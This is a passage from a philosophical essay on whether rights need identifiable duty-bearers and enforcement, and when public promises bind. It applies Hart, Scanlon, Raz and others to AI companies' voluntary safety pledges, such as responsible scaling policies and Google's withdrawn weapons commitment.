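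On this view, the right not to be tortured requires more than people refraining from torture. A state also needs police, courts and prisons, along with rules that keep their staff from torturing people. Without institutions, it is as unclear who must provide these as who must provide food. Conversely, some duties matching a right to be free from severe poverty fall on everyone. Tasioulas mentions a duty not to obstruct people who are trying to earn a living. In many poor countries, for example, social barriers keep women from working outside the home. Another such duty is not to help maintain an economic system that predictably and avoidably makes people poor.

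O'Neill could answer that the main duty behind a right to food is still the duty to provide food. Tasioulas doubts that anyone can say in general which duty is the main one. In a rich society with strong shared values, most people might be able to get food as long as nobody stops them from working.

Shue and Tasioulas seem right that the difference is a matter of degree. But a starving person who cannot work needs someone to bring food, and their reply so far leaves open who that is.

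### Whether a right can exist before anyone has the duty

Tasioulas's second reply is more ambitious. He argued that people can know that a right exists before they know who has the duty, and gave a right to be free from severe poverty as his example. In outline, his argument is:

1. Severe poverty seriously threatens several interests of every human being, including health, physical security, autonomy and friendship.
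2. The threat is serious enough to justify duties on others not to impoverish people, to protect them from poverty, and to help those who are already poor.
3. People can realistically perform those duties, given human nature and conditions in the modern world.
4. So every human being has a right to be free from severe poverty.

None of these steps establishes who must provide the food. Tasioulas considers that a further question, which often has several acceptable answers. The duty might fall on the state, the family, an international agency or some combination. In a farming society, the best way to protect the right may be to give people access to land, while after industrialization it may be to ensure enough jobs. He thinks the existence of several workable arrangements is no reason to doubt the right. If there were no workable arrangement, step 3 would fail and there would be no right.

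Sometimes it is clear who has the duty even without an institution. If only one person is present in an emergency and can easily help, that person has a duty to help. But Tasioulas admits that most cases of poverty are not like this, and that institutions will usually have to assign the duties before anyone can claim much.

He also distinguishes between unfulfilled and violated rights, which O'Neill's maternity example conflates. A right is *unfulfilled* if its holder does not securely get what it is a right to. Someone has *violated* it only if they had a duty and failed to perform it. Tasioulas grants that we may need to know who had the duty before accusing anyone of a violation. But a woman who gets no maternity benefits can have an unfulfilled right even if nobody has violated it.

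Whether this reply works depends largely on whether rights come before duties. Tasioulas follows Raz in thinking that they do, so a right can exist before it is settled who holds the duty. But if a claim and its duty are a single relation, a claim requires someone who owes the duty, just as a debt requires a debtor. Tasioulas could reply that someone does owe the duty but has not been identified yet. That is plausible when several people share a duty and only need to divide the work, but less so when no one has accepted any part of it and no rule assigns it.

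Philosophers still disagree about the objection. Tomalty (2014), in *The force of the claimability objection to the human right to subsistence*, argued that two replies fail on the usual interpretation of the right to subsistence. One reply is that rights need not be claimable, and the other is that this right already is. Tomalty thought a "practical" interpretation could still save the right. *The Claims and Duties of Socioeconomic Human Rights* concluded that there are no human rights to socioeconomic goods, but proposed that people have a right to "consideration" instead.

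### Nickel and Sen on goals and imperfect obligations

Critics have long said that economic and social rights are desirable goals and not real rights. Nickel (2005), in *Poverty and rights*, pointed out that the European Convention on Human Rights originally left them out, although an amendment in 1952 added a right to education. Nickel defended a short list of such rights, covering subsistence, basic health care and basic education. He argued that they are affordable enough to count as rights, and that many parties have duties to work towards ending severe poverty. A modest list makes it easier to show that each right has a matching duty, because it is more plausible that someone must provide basic schooling than that someone must provide everyone with a comfortable life.

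The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen went further and rejected the demand for a perfect obligation behind every right. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Rights*, Sen (2004) responded to the charge that human rights are conceptually "soft". He saw them as "primarily ethical demands", according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Rights as Aspirations*. On this view, human rights may inspire laws but are not merely proposals for legislation.

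Bruenig (2013), in *Amartya Sen*, quoted Sen's view that to assert a human right is to say that some freedom is important and that "we must seriously consider what we should do to help each other realize it". Sen compared this to saying that happiness matters, so asking whether human rights "really exist" is like asking whether happiness is really important.

The obligations that follow are partly perfect and partly imperfect. In *Children and Human Rights*, a lecture on Indian children, Sen said that human rights give reasons for action to anyone who can help protect a child's interests. Suppose several people on a beach hear a swimmer shouting for help. None has an assigned duty to swim out, and some may be unable to, but each has to think about what they could do. Someone who goes on reading a magazine has done wrong, even if no one had settled who in particular should go.

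Sen's view explains how a human right can matter before anyone has assigned the matching duties. But rights as he describes them give their holders less than O'Neill wanted, because a duty to consider helping may not lead to any help, and outsiders can't easily tell whether someone has seriously considered it.

### Company principles and pledges

The Universal Declaration specifies who has the right to a paid holiday but not who must provide it. A company's voluntary commitment usually has the opposite problem to a manifesto right of this kind. A safety pledge identifies the company making it, but often does not specify who is entitled to have it kept or exactly what the company will do.

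The first sentence in this table is an invented example of a manifesto right. The others are the invented examples used earlier to separate duties from aspirations.

| Sentence | Who has the duty? | Is there a definite act? | Who has a claim? | Can anyone enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone has a right to safe AI." | Nobody in particular | No | Everyone, supposedly | No |
| "We believe that advanced AI should benefit everyone." (website) | Nobody | No | Nobody | No |
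| "We will test each new model for a week before we release it." (website) | The company | Yes | Unclear | Not without some other law |
| "We will tell the customer within 72 hours if anyone steals the customer's data." (contract) | The company | Yes | The customer | Yes |

O'Neill's complaint about missing duty-bearers does not apply to the sentence about testing, because the company has said it will do the testing itself. It does apply to statements that spread responsibility over a large group, such as the "collective responsibility" in the Paris declaration. Such a statement is very close to a right to food in a country with no system for distributing it. Tasioulas could reply that the signatories already have duties to citizens and that the next step is to decide who does what. But until they decide, a citizen is in the same position as the woman with no maternity benefits.

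O'Neill also required a duty to have definite content. The "robust" controls in the White House accord and the testing "where appropriate" in the Paris Call are too indefinite to meet this requirement, although the signatories have accepted some responsibility. The later deadline for hiring an external auditor meets it, and also meets her requirement that a duty have an identifiable bearer.

A pledge may still create a duty even if nobody has a matching right. The argument is only that every right needs a matching duty. Critics who conclude that a company has no duty because nobody has a matching right are assuming that every duty also needs a right. The duty to give to charity counts against that assumption, since no particular person has a right to the donation.

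But the lack of a right-holder does matter to the public. If AI companies spent generously on safety out of conscience but owed it to nobody, everyone else would be living in something like Nowheresville. They might be quite safe, and could be grateful for it. If a company then cut its safety budget, they could criticize it for behaving badly, but they could not demand that it restore the money as something it owed them.

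Geuss's version applies much more widely, because most pledges come with no means of enforcement. People mean roughly this when they call AI principles "toothless", as the Council on Foreign Relations did in the title of Martin's article on the White House accord. But the term can also describe wording that leaves nothing to enforce. Martin criticized the accord for both faults, which need different remedies. If Congress gave a regulator the power to fine companies for breaking their principles, the regulator could act on the sentence about testing but not on "we believe that advanced AI should benefit everyone". Clear wording is useful even without a regulator, because it lets journalists and employees point to a specific failure.

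Some vague principles make more sense as ethical statements of the kind Sen described. "AI should benefit everyone" could mean that this goal is important and that the company will seriously consider how to achieve it. The company would then have accepted a small duty, which it would breach if it never considered the goal. A right to consideration could make such a duty more useful. For example, the company that promised to lend some computing power to outside safety researchers might reasonably owe each applicant a fair reading. If it threw applications away unread, the applicants would have a specific complaint, even though none of them had a right to the computing power.

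Feinberg's sympathy for manifesto writers is harder to extend to companies. He forgave poor people and their advocates for speaking of rights that did not exist yet, because they could only ask others to accept the matching duties. A company writing its own principles can create those duties itself. If it wants customers or the public to have a claim, it can state what it will do, and for whom, in a contract that they can rely on.

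## Can there be a duty that nobody can enforce?

Geuss thought that a right needs some agency to enforce it. If the same is true of duties, most safety pledges create none, however clearly companies word them. Legal philosophers have argued since the 1830s about whether duties need enforcement, but they have mostly discussed legal duties, where courts and penalties make enforcement look essential.

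### Duties as threats or predictions

In *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832), the English jurist John Austin gave the classic account of law as a set of threats. He described law in the strict sense as "law set by political superiors to political inferiors". A superior commands someone by expressing a wish and being willing and able to harm whoever ignores it. The harm is the *sanction*, and for Austin, having a duty just means being exposed to it. Even the smallest chance of the smallest harm was enough, but there had to be some chance. Austin called a law without a sanction "imperfect" and did not count it as a law in the strict sense.

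The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes reached a similar view by asking why people pay lawyers for advice. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), he told law students to look at the law as a "bad man" would. The bad man cares nothing for morality, but he wants to avoid prison and damages, so he needs to know what the courts will do to him. On this view, a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make someone suffer for doing or not doing something. Holmes said the duty to keep a contract likewise meant only that a person who broke it would have to pay damages. A company that publishes a pledge no court will act on would then have no legal duty to keep it. Holmes used the bad man to keep legal questions apart from moral ones, not to recommend living like him.

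The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen thought that laws are really addressed to officials. He described law as "the primary norm which stipulates the sanction", a formula Hart quoted in *The Variety of Laws*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). In Kelsen's view, the only law about murder, strictly speaking, is an instruction to officials to punish people who commit it. The ban is the "if" part of that instruction.

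Lawyers express a related idea in the maxim that where there is a right, there is a remedy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* calls the maxim ancient and cites the eighteenth-century English judge William Blackstone for it. Chief Justice John Marshall relied on Blackstone in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). President John Adams had appointed William Marbury a justice of the peace, but nobody delivered the signed commission before Adams left office, and the new Secretary of State, James Madison, withheld it. Marshall held that Marbury had a right to the commission and that the law gave him a remedy. But he held that the Supreme Court could not provide it, because the statute that let Marbury start his case there was unconstitutional, and Marbury never got his commission.

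The maxim supports Austin and Holmes only if it is a definition, so that someone without a remedy never had a right. But Marshall decided that Marbury had a right before he asked whether the law gave him a remedy. He added that the United States could hardly call itself a government of laws if it gave no remedy when someone violated a legal right. It would be pointless to demand that a legal system provide remedies if every right had one by definition.

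### Hart's objections

Hart thought that Austin's theory went wrong at the start. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, another chapter of the same book, he imagined a gunman who orders a man to hand over his money or be shot. The man was *obliged* to hand it over, but nobody would say that he *had an obligation* to. The first phrase is mainly about his beliefs and motives, since he expected serious harm and paid to avoid it. It also usually implies that he did pay. A conscript, by contrast, has an obligation to report for service even if he is sure that nobody will catch him, and even if he never reports.

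The sovereign in Austin's theory of law is much like a gunman who makes general threats and is usually obeyed. If one gunman's threat creates no obligation, it is hard to see why threats on a larger scale would.

Holmes's version replaces the man's fear with a prediction, which avoids the objection about motives. Hart had two further objections to predictive theories. First, if "he has an obligation" meant "he will probably suffer if he disobeys", it would be a contradiction to say that someone has an obligation to report for service but runs no risk because he has bribed the police and the court. Yet people say such things and understand them. Second, a court punishes someone *because* he broke a rule. If his obligation were only the likelihood of punishment, breaking the rule could not justify the punishment.

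Hart used a traffic light to illustrate what he thought a predictive theory misses. Someone who watches a busy street might learn that traffic will probably stop when the light turns red, much as clouds mean rain. Drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop and a ground for criticizing those who don't. Hart called this attitude the *internal point of view*. The bad man's point of view is external. Hart accepted that some people live like that, but he objected to a theory that described everyone as if they did. An AI company may have both an engineer who takes the internal view, holding back a model because the safety framework requires it, and a lawyer who takes the external view, asking only what the FTC would do about a release.

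Hart also argued that many laws do not threaten anyone. English law requires two witnesses for a valid will. Someone who uses only one commits no offence, but the will has no effect. A defender of Austin could call this invalidity a sanction. Hart replied that the rule against assault would still make sense as a standard of behaviour if a legislature abolished the penalty, but nothing would remain of the rule about witnesses if wills with one witness were just as valid. Similarly, there would be no rule for scoring goals if shots that missed also counted.

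Laws about wills and contracts give people powers in Hohfeld's sense. Hart thought promising rests on a simple rule of the same kind. This matters for voluntary commitments because a company that makes a promise is trying to put itself under a duty. A theory that contains only threats by superiors cannot explain how a company could do that.

Hart compared Kelsen's view to a theory that a game's rules address only the umpire and scorer, not the players. He also pointed out that a fine and a tax can take the same amount of money. A company that pays a $10 million fine for skipping a safety test has done something wrong, while one that pays $10 million in tax on its computing power has not. This difference is hard to explain if the law consists only of instructions to officials.

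These objections seem right, but Hart did not think that sanctions were irrelevant. He noticed that some rules do not create obligations. Under the etiquette of his day, a man ought to take off his hat indoors, but it would be misleading to say that he had a duty to. People speak of obligations when they insist on conformity and put serious pressure on those who deviate. That pressure may consist only of criticism or appeals to a person's sense of shame. Hart also accepted that there would be little point in talking about particular legal obligations if officials hardly ever punished anyone. A single duty can lack a sanction, but much of its point depends on people generally taking breaches of duty seriously.

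### Kramer on nominal rights

The sanction view still has a partial defender in Kramer. According to Frydrych (2015), in *The Architecture of Rights*, Kramer called a legal right "genuine" if it came with powers to enforce and waive it, and "nominal" if it did not. He also called a right "operative" if people regularly enforced it. This gives three classes:

- *Genuine and operative:* the powers of enforcement exist, and people regularly use them.
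- *Genuine but inoperative:* the powers exist, but the people who hold them usually do nothing about breaches.
- *Nominal and inoperative:* nobody has the power to enforce the right.

Kramer also thinks that a legal system cannot survive unless its laws are generally enforceable. But unlike Austin, he says in *Legal Rights and Moral Rights* that a duty makes conduct impermissible whether or not anyone prevents or punishes it, and he allows for legal duties that are "wholly unenforceable". So a company could have a duty even if the matching right were only nominal. Frydrych suspects that Kramer has since changed his test for a genuine right and now requires only that the right-holder be immune from losing it.

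Frydrych objected to calling unenforceable rights "nominal". He argued that such a right is a full legal right if it is valid law, and otherwise is not a legal right. He imagined someone who is the only person legally entitled to live on a piece of land and use it, but who cannot sue trespassers or have anyone else sue them. It would be odd to say that this person has no right to live there.

Still, Frydrych agreed that such a right is defective, for a reason that does not depend on threats. Raz had imagined a society of angels who always do their legal duty and so need no punishments. Frydrych pointed out that even angels could honestly disagree about what a duty requires. One angel might think she has to do one thing, while the angel she owes the duty to thinks she has to do two. They need someone with the authority to settle the question, because without a binding answer the duty may fail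 to guide either of them.

This is a better argument for enforcement than Austin's, and it applies to AI pledges. Even if the six companies that signed the White House accord were perfectly conscientious, they could disagree about whether a set of controls was "robust", and the accord gives nobody the authority to decide.

### Four hard cases

The law contains many duties that are difficult or impossible to enforce. A *time-barred debt*, for example, is one that the creditor has waited too long to sue for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such claims as "imperfect" legal rights, meaning real but unenforceable ones. In most American states, the creditor loses only the remedy, and the duty to pay remains. A debtor who pays anyway cannot get the money back by arguing that he no longer owed it, and a new promise to pay can make the debt enforceable again. In Wisconsin and Mississippi,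 however, the duty itself ends when the time runs out.

Most courts let the creditor keep the money, and the natural explanation is that the debtor owed it. Holmes could correctly reply that the difference between the states is a difference in what courts will do, but that does not explain why courts let the creditor keep the money.

*Sovereign immunity* means that nobody can sue a government in its own courts unless it consents. In *Perry v. United States* (1935), John Perry held a $10,000 government bond that promised repayment in gold coin of a fixed standard. Congress had cancelled such promises, and the Treasury offered him ordinary dollars. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the promise still bound the United States, and that its immunity from suit was a matter of procedure that did not make its contracts less binding. Perry still got nothing extra, because he had not shown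 that he lost anything by taking the dollars. On Hughes's view, immunity removes the remedy but not the duty. A legislature can remove the duty too, but it has to make the conduct lawful, and blocking lawsuits over the conduct is not enough.

A judge on a country's highest court has a duty to apply the law correctly, but no higher court can overrule her if she doesn't. In the United States, Congress can remove a Supreme Court justice for serious misconduct, but it does not do so for an honest mistake about the law. The bad man, if appointed to the court, might conclude that he could decide cases however he liked.

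Hart compared such a judge to the scorer in a game. As *Final But Not Infallible. Two Dimensions Of Judicial Decisions* (1998) explains, the score is in a sense whatever the scorer says it is, but the game also has a scoring rule, which the scorer has a duty to apply as well as he can. The players have to accept a bad call, but they can still say it was wrong. The judge therefore still has a duty, although nobody can enforce it.

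Kristan objected in *A Paradox of Hart's Fallible Finality* that this leads to a contradiction, because it is then sometimes legally correct to do what is not legally correct. He tested three solutions and concluded that none supported Hart's distinction between final and infallible decisions. But the contradiction seems to go away if the judge and the other officials have different duties. The judge failed in her duty to apply the statute, while the prison governor fulfils his own duty by carrying out her order.

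The highest court is also a problem for the view that every duty needs a sanction. Suppose a citizen has a duty only because an official must punish him for breaking it, and the official has that duty only because someone else must punish the official for neglecting it. The chain has to end with somebody whom nobody punishes, such as a judge on the highest court. Either that person has a duty without a sanction, or the duties of everyone below depend on what that person chooses to do.

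Suppose that a statute requires AI companies to report serious incidents and lets a regulator fine those that don't, but the regulator never does. The duty and the remedy both still exist, because the regulator could start issuing fines tomorrow. In Kramer's terms, any matching right would be genuine but inoperative if someone had powers to enforce and waive it. Austin could agree that there was a duty as long as there was the smallest chance of a fine. The bad man would ignore the statute, and would learn that he had been breaking it only after a stricter director took over the regulator.

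A neglected statute usually stays in force until the legislature repeals it, but a norm that depends entirely on public criticism can fade if people stop criticizing breaches. Hart described how unofficial rules decay as people first tolerate breaches they used to punish severely, and later stop noticing them.

Austin and Holmes were therefore wrong to treat enforcement as part of what a duty is. But not every pledge creates a legal duty. The debtor, the government, the judge and the companies in these examples had duties because of a contract, an office or a statute that courts recognize. A pledge on a company's website usually has no such source, so any duty it creates may be only moral. If its words express only an ideal, it may not create even a moral duty.

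### Fuller's two moralities

In *The Morality of Law*, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller (1964) distinguished the *morality of duty* from the *morality of aspiration*. The morality of duty sets the basic requirements people must meet to live or work together at all. People who break them deserve blame, but those who meet them don't usually earn praise. The morality of aspiration is about excellence, and it starts from the best that people can achieve. Someone who falls short of it may have wasted a talent but has not broken a rule.

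Fuller borrowed from Adam Smith the comparison of duties to the rules of grammar and aspirations to a critic's advice on how to write beautifully. A writer who breaks a rule of grammar has made a mistake, but a plain sentence isn't a mistake just because it could have been more beautiful.

He then imagined a scale that runs from the most obvious demands of social life up to the highest human achievements. A pointer marks where duty stops and aspiration begins, and people constantly argue about where it belongs. Fuller thought that if the pointer is too high, compulsory standards stifle experiment and spontaneity. If it is too low, people start to weigh their real obligations against their own ideals. His example was a poet who throws his wife into the river because he thinks, perhaps correctly, that he will write better poetry without her.

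What people expect of a company can also change. A few years ago, an AI company that invited outsiders to examine its safety measures was doing more than most people expected and might have earned praise. Now that the six signers of the White House accord have agreed to a deadline for hiring external auditors, people can reasonably blame any of them that misses it.

### The marks of a duty in a text

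Fuller's scale doesn't tell a reader where to put a particular sentence. But his contrast between blame and praise, together with the earlier arguments about what a duty needs, suggests five things to look for:

- *A definite act.* "We will test each new model" describes something that a company either does or doesn't do. "We care about testing" does not.
- *A threshold that the company can fail to reach.* A week of testing is such a threshold. "Ever safer models" is not, since a company can always do better and never clearly fails.
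- *A time.* Without a date or an event such as a release, a company that has done nothing can say that it hasn't got round to it yet.
- *A named actor.* This is close to O'Neill's requirement that a duty have an identifiable bearer. "The industry should" does not meet it.
- *Blame for a breach.* If the company falls short, people should be able to say that it did something wrong, and not merely that a better company would have done more.

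Blame is the most important of these five marks. If a company announces that it will double its number of customers by June, the announcement has a definite result, a threshold, a time and an actor, but a company that misses a sales target hasn't normally wronged anybody. The other four marks make it easier to see that a company hasn't done what it said, but they don't make that failure a breach of duty.

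A vague sentence can also state a real duty. Drivers have a legal duty to take reasonable care, which does not specify an exact speed or distance. This duty is workable because courts decide what reasonable care requires in particular cases. Most pledges have no court or other authority to do that, so vague words are a bigger problem in a pledge than in a statute. When someone accuses a company of deception, however, courts do distinguish firm commitments from aspirational ones.

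The next table applies the marks to three commitments. In its AI Principles, as revised in February 2025, Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company deploys a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field. The third commitment is the agreement to hire an auditor under the White House accord.

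| Mark | Google: oversight | OpenAI: safeguards | Accord: auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite act | Only in outline | Yes: no deployment without safeguards | Yes: hire an external auditor |
| Threshold | "Appropriate" | "High" capability, then "sufficiently" low risk | Having an auditor or not |
| Time | None | Before deployment | 31 December 2026 |
| Named actor | Google | OpenAI | Each of the six companies |
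| Blame or praise | Blame if there is no oversight; otherwise mostly a matter of doing better | Blame for deploying without safeguards | Blame for missing the date |

Google's sentence is mostly an aspiration, but it includes a small duty. If Google released a product with no human oversight, it would be hard to call that "appropriate", and critics could say the company had broken its word. Above that minimum, they could argue only that Google should do more.

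OpenAI's sentence is much closer to a duty throughout. In biology, for instance, the framework describes "High" capability as giving meaningful help to novices who want to create known biological threats. Outside researchers can investigate whether a model does that, but OpenAI's leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. If OpenAI deployed such a model with no safeguards, the breach would be obvious. If it deployed one with weak safeguards, OpenAI and its critics would be in the position of the two angels, except that OpenAI would also judge the dispute.

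The agreement about auditors has all five marks, although it requires less than OpenAI's framework does. A company could satisfy it by hiring an auditor who does a poor job. A precise duty can be easy to perform, and a company that wants to avoid criticism may prefer to make a small promise that it can prove it kept.

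## When does a public promise bind morally?

President Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", and a pledge could be that even if no court will enforce it. He may have meant only that a company would be embarrassed to ignore the accord. Taken literally, the phrase means that a signatory wrongs somebody if it fails to do what it said it would, even if nobody notices. People usually take on such duties by making promises, so it matters whether a company's announcement is a promise and, if so, to whom.

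### Promises, predictions, intentions and values

Companies publish a lot about their future conduct that isn't a promise. Anthropic's safety policies contain examples of each of these:

- *A prediction.* In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company expects to keep meeting its standard for stopping people from making known chemical and biological weapons with its models, but says it cannot guarantee this. An honest and careful forecaster who turns out to be wrong has not wronged anybody.
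- *A statement of intention.* The same policy introduced a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals that are "not hard commitments". Someone who announces an intention can change his mind, though he should warn people he knows are planning around it.
- *A declaration of values.* Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) includes the words "we are committed to developing AI responsibly and transparently". Despite the word "committed", this describes what the company cares about and specifies no act.
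- *A promise.* "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months", from version 3.0, gives an act and a time, and Anthropic did not call it a goal.

A promise gives someone else a say in whether the speaker may change her mind. A woman who intends to drive to the coast on Saturday can decide on Friday to stay at home, but if she has promised her brother a lift, she needs him to release her. Since people also use "will" for predictions and intentions, readers have to judge whether the speaker was inviting them to hold her to her words. Anthropic invited this in 2023, when it described its new policy to the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* and singled out its commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part.

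### Why promises bind

The philosopher David Hume found it mysterious that anyone could create a duty just by deciding to. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), he compared the idea to the Catholic doctrine that a priest's words turn bread into the body of Christ. He explained promising as a useful convention. He imagined two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would gain if they helped each other, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so both lose part of their harvest. People solved this problem by adopting a form of words with a penalty attached, which is that nobody will trust the speaker again if he fails. They keep their word out of self-interest at first, and come to see it as a moral duty once they appreciate how much everyone depends on the practice.

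On Hume's view, a company's announcement binds it if people have a settled practice of treating such announcements as promises. People have such a practice for "I promise to pay you back", but safety frameworks have existed only since 2023, and people still disagree about the rules.

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon thought that Hume's kind of account misplaced the wrong. If a man secretly breaks a promise to a dying friend, he does no damage to the practice of promising, but he seems to have wronged his friend. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon based the duty on the assurance that one person gives another. His "principle of fidelity" has six conditions, in which A makes the promise and B receives it:

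1. A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect that A will do X unless B agrees otherwise.
2. A knows that B wants to be assured of this.
3. A acts in order to give that assurance, and has good reason to think he has succeeded.
4. B knows that A has these beliefs and intentions.
5. A intends B to know this, and knows that B does.
6. B knows that A has this knowledge and intention.

If all six conditions hold, A must do X unless B consents to A not doing it or A has some special justification. It is enough that B wanted the assurance and got it, even if B would lose nothing by relying on A.

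Scanlon's principle seems circular. B can feel assured only if B already thinks that A has a reason to do X, but that reason is supposed to come from the assurance. The philosophers Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace made this objection in *Promises and Practices Revisited* (2003). They proposed combining the two accounts, so that the social practice gives A an initial reason to do X and Scanlon's principle adds a duty to B in particular.

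Scanlon also proposed a weaker principle, that even people who haven't promised anything must take due care not to lead others to form reasonable but false expectations about what they will do. A company could therefore wrong people by letting them believe it had made a promise when it hadn't.

Raz thought that promising is a *normative power*, meaning an ability to change one's duties by communicating the intention to do so. In his view, people have this power because being able to bind themselves to each other is valuable. The British philosopher David Owens developed a related view in *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012). He distinguished an interest in *information* about what someone will do from an interest in having *authority* over whether they do it, and thought that promises serve the interest in authority. For example, if a landlord promises his tenant not to sell the house,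 she not only learns what he is likely to do but can also decide whether he may sell.

The theories differ over what is owed to people who do not believe a promise. Suppose a man who never repays his debts promises to repay a friend, and she lends him the money without believing him. Scanlon's conditions do not hold, because he has not assured her of anything. Raz and Owens can still say that he owes her repayment, because he gave her the right to it. Sceptics about AI companies are often in her position. Williams and Freund wrote in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. It is hard to see how Anthropic owed them a pause on Scanlon's principle, whatever it owed to people who were more trusting.

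Each account has different implications for an announcement to the public at large:

| Account | Is the public a promisee? | What must the audience have done? | Who can release the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | Yes, if custom treats such announcements as promises | Whatever custom requires | Whoever custom allows |
| Scanlon | Only people who wanted the assurance and received it | Understood and believed it, but not necessarily acted on it | Each of those people, for themselves |
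| Raz | Yes, if the company communicated that it was binding itself to the public | Understood it, but not necessarily believed it | The people who received the right |
| Owens | Only if the announcement gives them authority over the company's decision | The same as for Raz | Whoever has that authority |

Many philosophers add that the promisee must accept the promise, or at least not refuse it. Silence is usually enough between friends, but it means less from millions of people who have never heard of the announcement.

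A bigger problem is who can release the company from its promise. If every member of the public had to consent, the company could never change its policy, however foolish it turned out to be. If nobody can release the company, its announcement is more like a vow. Someone who vows to stop drinking may have a real duty, but she owes it to herself and can probably release herself from it. A promise is therefore easier to identify when a smaller group asked for it, such as a government that negotiated a pledge or employees who threatened to leave.

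### Whether a company can promise

Some people object that a company cannot promise because only a being with a mind can. They argue that it has no intentions of its own, and that the people who wrote its policy may have left by the time the policy matters.

Philosophers such as Peter French, and later Christian List and Philip Pettit in *Group Agency* (2011), replied that organizations have procedures for making decisions, and that those decisions can differ from what any one member wants. Under version 3.0, for instance, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing directors. It is reasonable to call the result Anthropic's decision. A company's debts don't disappear when its treasurer retires, and it would be odd if its promises did. Someone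 who still believes that only humans have duties can say that whoever runs the company has a duty to see that it keeps its word.

It is harder to tell who can promise on a company's behalf. A shop assistant can promise a customer a refund but can't promise to close the shop. Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, is a long defence of a change to Anthropic's policy by the employee who led it. A commenter on the post wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. The image comes from Odysseus, who had his sailors tie him up so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. One engineer cannot commit a company, but if many employees give the same assurance and their employer knows and does nothing, people can reasonably take them to be speaking for it.

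### Escape clauses

A promise can have conditions. If a man promises to lend his neighbour a car on Saturday unless his daughter needs it, and she does, he doesn't break his promise by giving her the car. Similarly, an escape clause that a company announces at the start is part of its promise, and the company has nothing to apologize for when it uses the clause properly. But it shouldn't bring about the condition on purpose, just as the man shouldn't invent an errand for his daughter.

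The audience has to be able to find the clause when the company makes the promise. If the company adds the clause later, it is trying to change the promise, which normally requires the promisee's consent. In a safety framework, the company usually also decides whether the clause's condition holds.

An escape clause can create duties of its own. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked with Karnofsky on the original idea of such policies in 2023. In a passage Karnofsky quotes, METR suggested that a company might continue rather than pause if its rivals were taking unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other ways to stop them. The company should then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe. A company might find that admission almost as unpleasant as pausing.

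A general power to revise is much broader and can leave very little of the promise, as a loose revision clause can in a contract. Under version 3.0, Anthropic can publish a revision on the same day it takes effect.

### When rivals break their promises

Competition gives companies another excuse for breaking their promises. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone is better off if all companies are careful, but a company can gain a large advantage by cutting corners while the others are careful. A company might conclude that it need not keep its promise once its rivals have broken theirs.

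Some promises bind only if the other party keeps its side. If Hume's two farmers promise to help each other harvest and the first never turns up, the second owes no help, because each promised in return for the other's help. A pledge among companies could work the same way. But suppose two restaurants each promise their customers not to cook with peanut oil. If one breaks its promise, the other still owes its own customers what it promised, because the first restaurant could not release it from that promise. A safety promise to the public is more like the restaurants' promises.

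The company also knew it had competitors when it made the promise. Raz thought that a promise gives the promisor both a reason to perform and a reason to disregard some of the considerations against performing. If a promise to pause no longer binds once pausing would lose the company market share, it gives the company no reason to disregard the consideration most likely to tempt it.

A better argument is that keeping the promise would harm the people it was meant to protect. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. If so, this could be the "special justification" that Scanlon's principle allows. The company would still owe people an explanation and whatever protection it could provide. It would also need good evidence, because a company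 that wants to continue has a motive to accept this argument.

Karnofsky doubts that the prisoner's dilemma describes the industry, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, companies could not solve the problem by exchanging promises, and only regulation could restrain them all.

### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. They asked for a clear policy that the company would never build "warfare technology". That June, Google published its AI Principles, saying it would not design or deploy AI for weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people", for surveillance that violates international norms, or for technologies whose purpose goes against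 human rights. Sundar Pichai called the principles "concrete standards", but Google also said in the announcement that it was willing to adapt, and on its website that the list of refusals might evolve.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", and does not mention weapons. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited a global competition for leadership in AI in a blog post and argued that democracies should lead.

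Wildeford saw Google's reversal as part of a pattern in which companies make bold ethical commitments while the public is paying attention and drop them when their interests change. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also gradually reversed bans on military use between 2024 and 2026.

When Google deleted the list, it either ended its promise not to build a weapon or announced that it no longer intended to keep that promise. The deletion itself did not break the promise, because it did not involve building a weapon. For the general public, it is better to say that Google ended the promise, because Google had told people that the list could change and few of them had asked for the list.

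The employees who protested have a much stronger case. They wanted an assurance, Google knew this, and it published the list largely to give them one, so their case comes close to meeting all six of Scanlon's conditions. Google noted that the list might evolve, but this suggested changes as Google learned more, and competition with other countries was not a discovery about weapons. Unless those employees agreed to the change, Google still owes them what it promised and would breach that duty by building such weapons.

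### OpenAI's clause about rivals

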